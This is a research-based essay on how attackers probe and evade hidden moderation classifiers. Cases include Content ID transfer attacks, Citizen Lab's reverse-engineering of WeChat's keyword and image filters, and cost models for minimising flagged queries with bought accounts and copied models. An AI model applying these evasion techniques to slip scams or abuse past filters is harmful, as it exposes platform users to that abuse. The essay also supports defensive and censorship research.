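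Researchers have since fooled Content ID more systematically. *Attacks on copyright systems*, a University of Maryland project page, describes transfer attacks, which prepare an altered recording against one system and then use it on another. The recordings fooled Content ID with much smaller changes than random noise required, though the changes had to be larger than those needed to fool AudioTag, an online music-recognition service. Such attacks need few queries to the hidden system because the attacker does most of the work on another system.

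### When answers are slow, false or out of date

Defenders of secrecy reply that these attackers had unusually good conditions. The antivirus products answered about 35 queries a second, with no query limit and no false answers. YouTube told uploaders about a match within minutes or an hour. Ito and colleagues' attack needs billions of precise answers. An operator can remove part of that advantage by delaying results or falsifying some of them. Closing accounts after flagged queries may remove more, because binary searches produce many flags.

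The table shows how long each attack would take if the server allowed 100 queries a day per account and always answered truthfully.

| What the attacker wants | Answers needed | With one account | With 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decisive places in one malicious program | 67 | Less than a day | Less than a day |
| A set of tests like Smitelli's | 82 | Less than a day | Less than a day |
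| The weights of a linear rule with 100 features | 1,000 | 10 days | Less than a day |
| The data for a copy of one antivirus product | 8 million | 220 years | 80 days |
| A copy of a network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons | 5.3 billion | 146,000 years | 146 years |

The figure of 8 million queries is the average of 66.53 per program multiplied by the roughly 120,600 malicious programs in the data. An attacker who accepted a rougher copy could use fewer. Even so, a query limit can make a full copy of the classifier impractical while barely slowing an attacker who wants to get one item past it.

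Defenders also point out that a copy loses value when the operator changes the check. If the operator replaced the check every month, an attacker who needed 80 days to collect data would be combining answers from three versions.

Yang and colleagues measured how quickly their copies went out of date for the seven products they could follow for long enough. Average agreement between copy and product fell 1.59 percentage points over seven months, from 97.53% to 95.94%. Windows Defender changed most, and its copy lost 2.29 points. This suggests that ordinary updates do little to make a copy useless. But the researchers used the same test programs throughout, and an antivirus product is unlikely to reclassify a file it already classifies correctly, so the test does not show how well an old copy would predict decisions about new malware.

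The altered programs became less effective faster than the copies did. The average share that got past the products fell by about 7 percentage points over the seven months, and by about 16 for Windows Defender. Most of the altered programs still worked, although nothing suggests that the companies knew about the copies or were trying to make them obsolete.

A company that did try could make bigger changes than its usual updates. Yang and colleagues suggest updating detection rules more often, choosing at random among several independent sets of rules, and giving misleading answers to suspicious queries. They warn that some of these defences may reduce accuracy or slow the product down. Retraining on similar data may also change little, since similar classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. An attacker who needs only 67 answers to find a new way past the check can start again after every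 update.

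## Can an outcome be hidden from someone who controls other accounts?

Facebook hid phishing messages from everyone except the phisher who sent them, but this fails if the phisher also controls a receiving account. Researchers have documented this weakness best in WeChat, China's most popular chat app, by studying its filter from both ends of a conversation.

Chinese law holds internet companies responsible for what their users post, so WeChat's owner, Tencent, filters political content. It does this entirely on its own servers. WeChat used to notify users when it blocked a message, but *One App, Two Systems* (2016), a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, found that it had stopped. A blocked message still appears in the sender's chat but never reaches the recipient. The report also found that the keyword filter affected only accounts registered to mainland Chinese phone numbers,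 so the researchers could send a message from a Canadian account to a Chinese one and compare the two screens to see whether it had been blocked.

### What two accounts revealed about an image filter

Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This* (2018) used this approach on Moments, the WeChat feed where people share photos and posts with friends. The researchers posted each test image from an international account and looked for it 60 seconds later from a Chinese one. The image was either there or gone, so each query gave a yes-or-no answer.

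Researchers found that WeChat runs two separate checks on images. One looks for forbidden keyword combinations in any text in the image. They made images out of 876 combinations that WeChat had recently blocked in group text chats, and WeChat removed 309 of the images (35%), so the image filter had its own keyword list.

The other check looks for banned pictures. To learn how it recognised them, the researchers altered 15 banned images in various ways and recorded which ones WeChat still removed.

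| Change to the 15 images | Still removed |
|---|---|
| Mirrored left to right | 0 |
| Rotated by a quarter turn | 0 |
| Squeezed to 70% of their height | 0 |
| Squeezed to 70% of their width | 1 |
| Colours inverted | 11 |
| Reduced to pure black and white | 13 |

A mirrored portrait of the dissident Liu Xiaobo got past WeChat's filter, though a classifier that recognised subjects should have caught it. Tencent sells such a classifier, and it identified knives in a picture equally well after the researchers mirrored the picture. They concluded that WeChat compared each upload with a list of specific pictures, and that the comparison depended more on the edges of shapes than on colours.

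They learned more about the check that reads text. Most programs that read text in images first convert colour to shades of grey, using one of several common formulas. If the text and background turn into the same grey, a person can read the text in the original image but the program cannot. The researchers tried three formulas with six text colours, and only one formula hid the text every time. They used it to make 150 more images, and all 150 got through. The tests identified a step inside a program the researchers could not see and revealed a general weakness in the filter.

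Citizen Lab could not determine exactly how the pictures were compared. A Tencent patent from 2008 and an Intel document from 2016 each described a method, but neither matched all the results. Citizen Lab also ruled out automated attacks on the text reader because the ones it knew of needed confidence scores. This obstacle is less important now that attacks on image classifiers can work using only the classifier's decisions.

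### Finding the words behind a blocked article

Chinese platforms generally automate censorship with keyword lists, according to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*. WeChat's list contains keyword combinations, and the filter blocks a message only if every part of a combination appears somewhere in the message. This lets WeChat block messages that mention both Xi Jinping and three consecutive terms in office without blocking every message about Xi.

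To discover forbidden keyword combinations, researchers send news articles through WeChat. If an article doesn't arrive, they know that it contains a forbidden combination, but not which one. In *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering*, Xiong and Knockel (2019) looked for a way to identify the combination with fewer messages, because WeChat had made accounts harder to register. They borrowed ideas from group testing, which finds a few positive samples among many by testing them in batches.

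As a simplified example, suppose WeChat blocks a 1,024-word article because two of its words appear together. The researcher sends the first 512 words. If they arrive, he needs a longer opening to trigger the block, and if they don't, a shorter one may be enough. Each test halves the remaining possibilities, so ten tests find the shortest opening that WeChat blocks. The last word of that opening must belong to the combination, because the opening gets through without that word.

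He then adds that word to every test message and repeats the search on the text before it, which takes at most ten more messages. He also needs two messages to check whether the words he has found so far are enough alone, for a total of 22. Even someone who knew he was looking for a pair would need at least 19 messages, because 1,024 words can form about 524,000 pairs. Each further word in a combination adds about 11 messages. Deleting the article's words one at a time would take about a thousand messages.

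Real Chinese text is harder to search because it has no spaces between words and two parts of a combination can share a character. Xiong and Knockel's method handles both problems, and on average it needed 10.3% as many messages as the earlier method (35.47 per article compared with 342.72, according to a summary of the paper by Lantern, a maker of anti-censorship software). The earlier method also gave the wrong combination in 44% of test cases, mostly because it missed parts that appeared more than once. If a word appears twice, deleting just one copy leaves the message blocked, so a careless tester can conclude that neither copy matters.

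The researchers collected their data, 5,521 articles and 1,956 confirmed combinations, in just over a year. WeChat did not show the sender the outcome of each test, but the researchers could still see it by using a second account.

### Answers from Tencent's other services

An outsider can sometimes test a filter without an account. Knockel and Ruan (2021), in *Measuring QQMail’s automated email censorship in China*, tested Tencent's email service by connecting to its mail server as another email provider would. They addressed their test messages to a nonexistent mailbox so that no real user would receive them. The server replied that the mailbox was unavailable when a message was harmless, but replied "Mail content denied" when it contained forbidden text.

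In about five and a half weeks, they found 173 forbidden combinations. QQMail blocked their IP address for about a day if they sent tests too quickly, so they slowed down to one test every 30 seconds, which still allowed 2,880 a day.

Some forbidden combinations in QQMail's filter had exceptions, which were other words that made the server accept the message. Knockel and Ruan found 43 exceptions, including 38 for a single combination. Many were politically sensitive themselves, and the researchers could not explain why they were there.

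These exceptions interfered with Xiong and Knockel's method, which assumes that shorter messages are no more likely to trigger a block than longer ones. Cutting text during a search could remove an exception and make a different combination take effect, so the result might include unnecessary words. Knockel and Ruan solved this by rerunning the method on its own result until nothing changed. An operator could deliberately add exceptions to confuse people who test the filter, but this fix suggests that an attacker would need only some extra queries to handle them. Each exception would also give abusers a way past the filter.

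Tencent's blogging service, Qzone, revealed much of WeChat's image list. When Citizen Lab automated its image tests on WeChat, the app banned the test accounts as suspected spam, so Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This 2* (2019) used Qzone instead. When Qzone filtered an image, it showed the uploader a notice in its place saying that the original had been deleted. A program uploaded images for more than five weeks without losing its account, and found 220 that Qzone filtered.

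The researchers then checked how well Qzone's decisions predicted WeChat's. They picked 30 of the filtered images at random, and Qzone still blocked 29. Moments removed 24 of those 29, and 27 disappeared from Moments, group chat or both. This suggests that Tencent gained little by hiding a verdict in one service while showing it in another. But the comparison started with images that Qzone had blocked, so it doesn't show how many of WeChat's banned images Qzone would have let through.

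### Showing a post to fewer people

A social network can make a hidden limit on visibility, which users often call a "shadow ban", harder to detect by showing a post to fewer people instead of hiding it completely. Moments hid a post from every Chinese account except the poster's own, so one other Chinese account was enough to detect it. With a partial limit, a post might be missing from one person's feed for ordinary reasons.

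Suppose a network normally shows a post to 40% of the poster's contacts, and a hidden limit cuts that to 20%. An attacker with ten observing accounts would expect four of them to see a normal post and two to see a restricted one. But about 17% of normal posts would reach two or fewer of those accounts, so he could not be sure a post was restricted. With 100 accounts, he would expect 40 to see a normal post and 20 to see a restricted one, and fewer than one in 10,000 normal posts would reach 20 or fewer. He could get similar evidence with fewer accounts by posting many comparable items.

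A partial limit therefore forces the attacker to use more accounts or more posts, much as random false answers do. But it still lets half of the usual audience see the abuse, which may be acceptable for an annoying advertisement but not for a phishing link.

Inconsistent decisions also make a filter harder to study. The halving search works because the same text gets the same answer every time, as it did on QQMail. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), AI tools in China now commonly scan content first and leave final judgements to human reviewers, especially in ambiguous cases. Reviewers may disagree about the same post, and an attacker may have to wait for their decision. Even people who can see the outcomes may not understand them. The *Digital Rights Report July 2026* from the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) summarises an essay by a WeChat blogger who could find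 no logic in the automatic system that rejected readers' apparently harmless comments. However, the blogger was an ordinary user who wasn't testing the system with thousands of controlled messages.

### Response time as a leak

An operator that hides its decision can still reveal which check it used by how long it takes. On WeChat Moments, other people could typically see an image with forbidden text for 5 to 30 seconds before WeChat removed it. Pictures that matched the banned list lasted no more than about 10 seconds. Citizen Lab inferred that reading text took more computing than comparing pictures, although it did not measure the delays systematically. Someone watching from a second account could sometimes guess which check had caught an image, because one that lasted 20 seconds had probably failed on its text.

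A delay can reveal even more about items that pass. Suppose a mail service delivers most messages in 0.1 seconds but gives the most suspicious 1% a further check that takes two seconds. If a message arrives after 2.1 seconds, the sender learns that it looked suspicious, even though the service cleared it. He can change the wording until the delay disappears. This gives him some of the information that a confidence score would.

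Random variation in delivery times makes the delay from an extra check harder to detect, but not impossible. Suppose delivery times vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds and the check adds 0.1 seconds. The sender can't detect that delay from a single message. If the sender repeats the test 100 times, the uncertainty in the average falls to 0.05 seconds (0.5 ÷ √100), half the added delay, and the delay starts to become detectable.

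The service can close this leak by delivering every message after the same delay, which would be 2.1 seconds in the example. If it handled a million messages, 990,000 of them would each wait two seconds longer than necessary, or 550 hours in total. The delay also has to cover the slowest check, because any message that took longer would still stand out. Two seconds hardly matter for email but would be annoying in a game or a live chat.

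Detached processing delivers the item immediately and runs the slow check afterwards, so the delivery time cannot depend on the result. Citizen Lab found that WeChat handled images in chats this way. The server computed each image's MD5 hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anything in the file changes, and looked for it in an index of known banned files. If the hash was not there, WeChat delivered the image and queued it for the two slow checks. If either check found the image sensitive, WeChat added its hash to the index and blocked the same file the next time someone sent it, even seconds later.

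This design always let the first copy through. It could also let through the first copy of every altered version, even if the sender had changed only the picture's metadata, though some versions of the app undid such changes by re-encoding images before sending them. A censor who wants to stop a picture from spreading to millions of people may accept these misses, but a mail service cannot accept them for phishing, because one delivered message may be enough to steal a password.

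Detached processing misled experienced researchers at Citizen Lab, who controlled both accounts, until they sent the same file twice. In 2017 they had found little image filtering in chats on one day and much more on the next, and had concluded that WeChat filtered group chats less than Moments. Their own tests had added the images to the index, and they had sent many of the images only once. When they repeated the comparison with 111 banned images, WeChat blocked 107 in both group chats and Moments, two only in group chats and two only on Moments. It blocked just 36 in chats between two people.

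### How one chat exposed surveillance in another

The index also revealed checks that had no effect on the people whose files WeChat was checking. WeChat did not censor conversations between international accounts, so every file arrived and nobody in the conversation could tell whether WeChat had analysed it. For *We Chat, They Watch* (2020), Citizen Lab sent new, politically sensitive files between Canadian accounts, and then sent the same files to a group that included a Chinese account. If WeChat had analysed a file in the first chat, its hash would already be in the index and the Chinese account would not receive it.

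WeChat had never blocked a new document the first time anyone sent it to a Chinese account, so testing three documents was enough. Images were harder to test because, by late 2019, WeChat could sometimes block a new one immediately. The researchers therefore compared 60 images they had already sent between Canadian accounts with 60 they had not.

The researchers' third test used a weakness in MD5 that lets anyone prepare two different files with the same hash. In the 2019 study, they had used about five hours of computing time to give their own logo the same hash as a banned picture of Liu Xiaobo, and WeChat then blocked the logo too. This method can forge a flag, but not against a picture that is already circulating, because the forger has to prepare both files together. In 2020 they made 20 such pairs, sent the sensitive pictures between Canadian accounts, and sent only the harmless ones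 to the Chinese account.

| What the Chinese account was due to receive | Blocked after a first sending between Canadian accounts | Blocked without one |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents | 3 of 3 | 0 of at least 100 |
| Sensitive images | 60 of 60 | 49 of 60 |
| Harmless images with the hash of a sensitive one | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Citizen Lab calculated that a difference as large as the one for sensitive images would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The third test needs no statistics, because WeChat's only reason to block the harmless images was that it had analysed their counterparts in the other chat.

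The evidence also lasted. In all ten attempts, the researchers recalled a document immediately after sending it, and WeChat still blocked it for the Chinese account an hour later. In the 2019 study, they added 198 altered images to the index and tested them over about a month, and WeChat still blocked 187.

Tencent's privacy policies had not made this analysis clear to users, and the company did not answer Citizen Lab's questions about it. The researchers discovered it only because Tencent used what it learned in one chat to block files in another. They acknowledged that their experiments could not have revealed whether WeChat recorded the hashes of files it was not currently blocking anywhere.

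### Where hiding works

An operator cannot protect other people from an item, such as a phishing message, without changing what they receive. It could still deliver the message to the sender's other accounts, but it would first have to identify them. If it mistakes a victim's account for one of the sender's, the victim gets the message.

An outcome is easier to hide when nobody else was supposed to receive the item. In Apple's plan to review private photo libraries, a match would not have changed anything on another person's phone, so an attacker with a hundred other accounts could not have used them to see whether his first account had matches.

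This protection depends on the operator not reusing its findings where others can see them. Suppose a photo service reviewed private libraries in secret and added each image it newly confirmed as abusive to a list that it also used to block shared albums. An attacker could put an image in one account's private library and later try to share the same file from another account. If the second account could share the file before but no longer can, the attacker has learned something about the review. WeChat's index leaked in this way, and people using other browsers can see verdicts from Google's phishing blocklist for the same reason. To keep the review secret, the service would have to leave new findings off the shared list, so other people would continue to receive images it already knew were abusive.

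## Do account penalties hold against bought accounts and careful queries?

When Citizen Lab automated its image tests on WeChat, the app banned the test accounts. Any operator can respond to probing this way, even if it cannot hide its verdicts. Bans deter an attacker only if they are frequent and new accounts are expensive, so he can try to choose queries that the detector rarely flags and buy cheap accounts. If the model on the device closely resembles the one on the server, he may need hardly any queries.

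### Two prices for a query

Debenedetti and colleagues express the attacker's total bill as:

cost = (total queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × penalty)

Every query incurs the base cost, which includes bandwidth, storage and any slowdown the operator imposes on heavy users. A flagged query also incurs the penalty, which is mainly the cost of replacing a suspended account. The researchers estimated the penalty at 1,000 to 10,000 times the base cost, based on the rules Facebook and Twitter published in 2023. Facebook, for example, let people upload 1,000 photos to an album but blocked an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten.

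Earlier research had counted only the total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues ran five existing attacks on an image classifier and counted the flagged queries separately. Flagged queries made up between 50% and 84% of the total. RayS, the attack that needed the fewest queries, used 328, of which the classifier flagged 244. In a binary search, about half of the queries fall on the flagged side.

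### Fewer flags for more queries

An attacker can reduce his flagged queries by using the strategy from the egg-dropping puzzle. In the earlier search for a mail service's limit of 137 messages, halving took ten queries and got six refusals, while counting up took 138 queries and got one. The sender could instead make two passes, first trying 32, 64, 96, 128 and 160. He learns from the refusal at 160 that the limit is between 128 and 159, so he then tries 129, 130 and so on until the service refuses 138. This takes 15 queries and gets two refusals.

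The table compares the three methods for a search over 1,000 steps, with a base cost of $0.001 per query.

| Method | Queries | Flagged | Cost with a $1 penalty | Cost with a $100 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | about 10 | about 5 | $5.01 | $500.01 |
| Two passes | up to 63 | 2 | $2.06 | $200.06 |
| One pass | up to 1,000 | 1 | $2.00 | $101.00 |

Halving is cheapest only if the penalty is less than about 18 times the base cost. Above about 940 times the base cost, a single pass is cheapest even when it needs all 1,000 queries. A higher penalty still raises the attacker's costs, but a careful attacker pays about a fifth of what halving would cost.

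Attacks on image classifiers repeat the search many times, so they produce more than one flagged query. Most also include a step that the puzzle does not help with. The attacker starts from an image on the decision boundary, changes it slightly in random directions, and uses the results to choose which way to move next. The classifier flags about half of these changed images. Each answer gives one bit of information, so the attacker learns about two bits per flagged query, compared with about ten bits from a single pass through 1,000 steps.

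OPT, an old and inefficient attack, improved most when Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned it, because it spends 98% of its queries measuring distances to the boundary. Its flagged queries fell from 4,975 to 686, a factor of 7.3. The newer HopSkipJump attack spends 93% of its queries on random directions, and its flagged queries fell by a factor of only about 1.5.

These savings required far more unflagged queries. OPT's rose about 350-fold, from roughly 4,800 to 1.7 million. With two passes instead of one, OPT made about a quarter as many flagged queries as the original attack and less than five times as many unflagged ones. For RayS, a two-pass version that stopped each search early reduced both flagged and unflagged queries.

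### 79 flagged queries in place of 172

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested RayS on a commercial service that detects explicit images, using 200 pictures. For the same typical amount of alteration, the original attack made 225 queries and the service flagged 172 of them, while the redesigned attack made 311 and had 79 flagged. Because the redesigned attack makes 86 more queries but has 93 fewer flagged, it is cheaper even if the penalty for a flagged query is slightly smaller than the base cost of a query. The alterations were noticeable, but the images remained explicit.

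The service imposed no penalty, because it expects customers to send explicit images, and it charged the same for every query. The experiment therefore shows how often a real detector would flag a careful attacker, but not whether closing accounts would have stopped the attacker. If each account lasted for seven flags, the careful attacker would need 12 accounts and the other attacker would need 25. Fewer may be needed on Facebook, where the seventh violation led to only a one-day restriction that a patient attacker could wait out.

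It may also understate the difficulty. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evasion, even a few hundred bad queries are more than enough to alert defenders. Spreading 79 flagged queries over 12 accounts avoids alerting them only if the operator does not connect the accounts.

### When unflagged queries add up

The redesigned attacks treated unflagged queries as almost free. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) objected in *Rewriting the Budget* that a million unflagged queries can cost more than a hundred flagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, a hundred flagged queries might use up ten accounts. X also limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, so a million unflagged queries would need about 400 accounts if the attacker replaced each one when it reached the limit. The attacker could instead reuse the accounts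 the next day, which would take fewer accounts but more time.

Salmani and colleagues adjusted the search to the ratio between the two prices. If a flagged query costs r times as much as an unflagged one, the next test goes at:

accepted end of the range + (length of the range ÷ (r + 1))

If flagged and unflagged queries cost the same, this method is ordinary halving. If a flagged query costs nine times as much, the attacker tests a tenth of the way along, where the classifier will probably accept the item. If it costs far more than that, the attacker moves one step at a time. When a flagged query cost 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, halving cost about 2.5 times as much as this method.

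They also reduced flags in the random-direction step, which Debenedetti and colleagues had thought would be hard. The attacker starts from a point slightly inside the accepted region, so the classifier flags fewer than half of his variations, and he gives the rarer flagged answers more weight. When each flagged query counted as 100 or 1,000 unflagged ones, this change alone made the final alteration to the image about 40% smaller for the same weighted query total. The new attacks beat the best 2023 attack in the comparison even when only flagged queries counted. The 2023 results therefore do not set a lower limit on how many flags an attacker needs.

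### What a replacement account costs

The cheapest new accounts cost a few cents. Most online services text new users a code to enter when they sign up, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell access to these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index that tracks the price of this access daily across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

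| Platform | Average price per code | Country | Average price per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $0.08 | United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| X | $0.10 | United States | $0.26 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | Australia | $3.24 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | Japan | $4.93 |

When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At $0.26 per attempt with no refunds, a verified account would cost about $1.24 with the first vendor and $0.29 with the second. The researchers attributed much of the difference to virtual phone numbers, which many platforms have learned to block. Numbers from physical SIM cards are harder to distinguish from those of ordinary customers.

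Operators and governments can influence these prices. An American number cost about $3 for WhatsApp but 8 cents for X, according to The Jerusalem Post. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, suggested that WhatsApp may vet new accounts more strictly. The high prices in Japan and Australia reflect SIM card costs and photo ID requirements.

An attacker can pay less per account by using one phone number for several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, calculated the saving from prices that an earlier study of Google accounts recorded in 2013 and 2014. A single-use code cost 14 cents. A SIM card cost up to 42 cents but could verify at least five accounts, which is at most 8.4 cents per account. An email address and a CAPTCHA added about half a cent, so reusing a SIM card cut the total per account from 14.6 to 9 cents, or to 3.4 cents if the card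 cost 14 cents. An operator that assumed one number per account would therefore overestimate the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3, or about 1.2 to 4.3 with recent American and British code prices.

Raising the price of single-use codes would not have helped in this model, because the attacker used SIM cards. A limit of three accounts per number removed the saving at the higher SIM price, and a limit of one removed it at the lower price. Such a limit does not affect an honest person with one account, but it does affect people who keep several accounts on one phone.

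### Accounts with a history

Creating new accounts may not be enough to get around account penalties, because a server can treat new accounts with suspicion. Stein and colleagues wrote that attackers created fake Facebook accounts in parallel to avoid per-account limits, but these accounts lacked trusted connections and history. Stolen accounts had both, so attackers valued them more and used them more carefully. A fake account's value to an attacker also depended on how long it lasted, so Facebook could reduce that value by catching the account early.

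Accounts with a history cost far more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found 38,253 social media accounts for sale on 11 marketplaces, at a median asking price of $157. Only 185 had verified status, all on YouTube.

Asking prices can be much higher than sale prices. According to *Chameleon Channels* (2025), one marketplace listed 25,404 accounts for a total of $366.7 million, or about $14,400 each. The 1,590 transactions with a disclosed amount totaled $1.16 million, or about $730 each. The accounts that sold may have been smaller, and the data does not include private sales.

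Requiring proof of identity can also raise the price of a new account. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Web fraud enters a new age* that complete synthetic identities, which can pass such checks, sell for as little as $200. But DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a seller advertising TikTok accounts that have already been through China's real-name registration. It also found high-trust Google advertising accounts for sale for between £5 and €300. An identity check therefore does not prove that the person using an account is the one who passed the check.

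### The price of one disguised image

The table uses these prices to estimate what the two attacks on the commercial image detector would have cost on a platform that closed accounts. The first two cost columns are for a platform where an account lasts for seven flags, and the last is for one that closes an account after its first flag.

| Type of account | Price | Careful attack, 12 accounts | Original attack, 25 accounts | Careful attack, 79 accounts |
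|---|---|---|---|---|
| New account on X | $0.10 | $1.20 | $2.50 | $7.90 |
| New American WhatsApp account | $3 | $36 | $75 | $237 |
| Account with a history | $157 | $1,884 | $3,925 | $12,403 |
| Account requiring a synthetic identity | $200 | $2,400 | $5,000 | $15,800 |

Careful querying roughly halves the attacker's costs, while the type of account changes them by a factor of 2,000. Closing accounts gives an operator little protection if it sells the cheapest ones for the price of a text message. Closing them after one flag helps more, but it would also punish many honest users, as the earlier calculation of wrongful suspensions showed.

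Whether $1,884 deters an attacker depends on what he can do with the result. It is a lot to pay to post one explicit picture, but if he learns a disguise that works for 100,000 scam messages, it comes to less than two cents a message.

### Screening candidates on the copied first stage

The costs so far assume that the attacker tests every altered item against the server. An attacker with a copy of the device's model can first screen thousands of altered items without using any accounts, then submit only those the copy accepts. If the server can block an item by itself, the cost then depends on how many of the submitted items the server also accepts.

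If the server accepts a share s of them, the attacker needs on average:

submissions per success = 1 ÷ s

All but one of these are flagged queries. The table uses accounts that last for seven flags.

| Survivors that also pass the server | Submissions per success | Flagged queries per success | Cost with $157 accounts | Cost with $0.10 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 19 | $426 | 27 cents |
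| 50% | 2 | 1 | $22 | 1.4 cents |
| 95% | 1.05 | 0.05 | $1.18 | less than 0.1 cents |

The figures are averages. If each submission has a 5% chance of success, the first 20 all fail 36% of the time, and the attacker needs 59 submissions for a 95% chance of at least one success.

At 95%, the server's secrecy helps very little, because the attacker rarely needs to learn anything from the server. Making accounts expensive does not help much either, because the attacker hardly ever loses one. An operator therefore has as much reason to make the second stage independent of the first as to keep it secret.

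Two stages are independent here if items that pass the first are no more likely than others to pass the second. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 versions of a scam message, of which the device accepts 100 and the server would accept 50. If the stages are independent, the server will accept about five of the 100 that pass the device. If the server makes the same mistakes as the device, all 50 may be among those 100. The server catches 95% of the original 1,000 in either case, so that figure does not measure how well it catches items that have passed the device. The operator can measure this by altering items to fool its own device model and counting how many the server accepts.

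Penalties are even less effective against forged flags when both stages must flag an item. A forger then risks a penalty only when his forgery works. If the server clears his harmless picture, the query is unflagged and he pays only the base price.

### When the second stage resembles the first

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that a copied model can be a very good guide to a hidden one. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) altered 2,000 photographs to fool models they could inspect, then tested the photographs on other models they had not queried. Some models had ordinary training, while others had adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data to make a model harder to fool. The table gives the average accuracy on the altered photographs of the models they had not queried, and the number of submissions per success, counting every error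 as a success.

| Model the attacker can inspect | Hidden model | Hidden model's accuracy | Submissions per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 33% | 1.5 |
| Ordinary | Hardened | 48% | 1.9 |
| Hardened | Ordinary | 27% | 1.4 |
| Hardened | Hardened | 13% | 1.2 |

Hardening the hidden model helped against images made on an ordinary model. But hardened models were most vulnerable to images made on other hardened models, apparently because the training made them rely on similar features. An operator that hardens both stages in the same way may therefore help attackers fool the server. The experiment used only one kind of adversarial training, so it does not show what would happen if the two stages were trained differently.

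These success rates probably overstate how often the attacks would work against abuse detection. Any wrong label counted as a success, even one breed of dog mistaken for another, whereas an abuser needs the server to label a harmful item harmless. The models had also learned to classify the same collection of photographs. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that research on such attacks overstates their success when the attacker knows what data the hidden model learned from, or how many classes it has. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) likewise attributes success to the similarity between the attacker's model and the hidden one. An operator can therefore make a copy of the first stage less useful to attackers by training the second stage on separate data.

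Even if images that fool a copy of the model often fail on the server, the copy can reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, call the success of attacks that rely only on a copy "inconsistent", and instead use the copy to guide a search on the hidden model. The attacker uses the copy to find a direction in which the decision boundary might be closer, and tests it alongside random directions. One version of the method gives this direction more weight when the hidden model's answers support it and less when they do not. With only yes-or-no answers, the method needed fewer queries than 11 existing attacks on two standard collections of images. An attacker who obtained the copy from an app did not need any queries to get it. Someone who had to train a copy on the server's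 answers would first need to submit many items that the server flags, as Debenedetti and colleagues point out.

Information about the sender, such as an account's age or how often it posts, makes the server even more independent of the device's model, because screening on that model cannot change this information. But *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) acknowledges that an attacker who buys an account created years ago, with a believable history of posts, gets past checks on its age and posting rate. The way the buyer uses the account may still reveal the change of owner. In the paper's example, an account posts about a quiet hobby for six years and then posts coordinated political messages for six weeks. The researchers had not tried to detect such changes, which would require the server to compare an account's recent activity with its past.

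## Can the server tell a prober from an honest user?

Closing accounts deters a prober only if the operator can recognise him. Selective false answers and Microsoft's idea of blocking only some of a malware author's files also depend on recognising him. A single query is rarely enough to identify a prober, because one altered picture looks much like an honest user's. Operators therefore have to look across many queries, which researchers call stateful detection.

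How well the server can tell a prober from an honest user depends on what the prober wants. A prober trying to get one item past the check sends many similar versions of it, but one building a surrogate model sends thousands of different items, each of which may look ordinary.

### Looking for near-copies within an account

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced this kind of defence for image classifiers. The server keeps a record of each account's recent queries, storing 256 numbers for each picture instead of the picture itself. A neural network produces these numbers, and it is trained to give similar numbers to a picture and a slightly rotated or brightened copy.

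When a new query arrives, the server finds the 50 most similar queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the server closes the account and clears its history. The researchers set the threshold so that it would wrongly flag 0.1% of ordinary images. They also suggested waiting for a random number of further queries before closing the account, so that the attacker could not tell which query had triggered the detection.

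In tests, two attacks that use only yes-or-no answers always succeeded eventually, but the server detected both many times. The first needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 detections, and the second needed 325,200 and set off 6,377. The attacker loses an account with each detection, so the first attack would cost about $29 with new X accounts at ten cents each, or about $45,000 with $157 accounts that have a history.

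Both attacks got about 51 queries from each account. That is almost the minimum, because the server needs 50 earlier queries before it can flag anything. An attacker who knows this can switch accounts after every 50 queries and never trigger a detection. He still needs hundreds of accounts, but he keeps them all and can reuse them once the server deletes their old queries.

Newer attacks need far fewer accounts. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that four yes-or-no attacks against the 2019 design used between 3 and 21 accounts each.

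### One store for every account

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with the queries from all accounts, so an attacker gains no advantage from using many accounts. This shared store holds far more pictures than a store for one account, so Blacklight needs a quicker way to compare them.

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Blacklight first rounds these numbers coarsely, which removes tiny changes. It then hashes each of the 3,053 runs of 20 consecutive numbers together with a secret value. The 50 largest hashes become the photograph's fingerprint. If more than 25 of them also appear in the fingerprint of any earlier query, the server refuses the new query.

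Changing one of the 3,072 numbers affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average it changes fewer than one of the 50 hashes. Two versions of the same picture therefore usually have nearly the same fingerprint. The attacker cannot work out which hashes Blacklight has kept without knowing the secret value.

Suppose an attacker divides 1,000 versions of a picture among 50 accounts, so that each account sends 20. The 2019 design flags none of the accounts, because each sends fewer than 50 queries. Blacklight compares pictures regardless of which account sent them, so it can match the second version to the first, and buying more accounts does not help the attacker.

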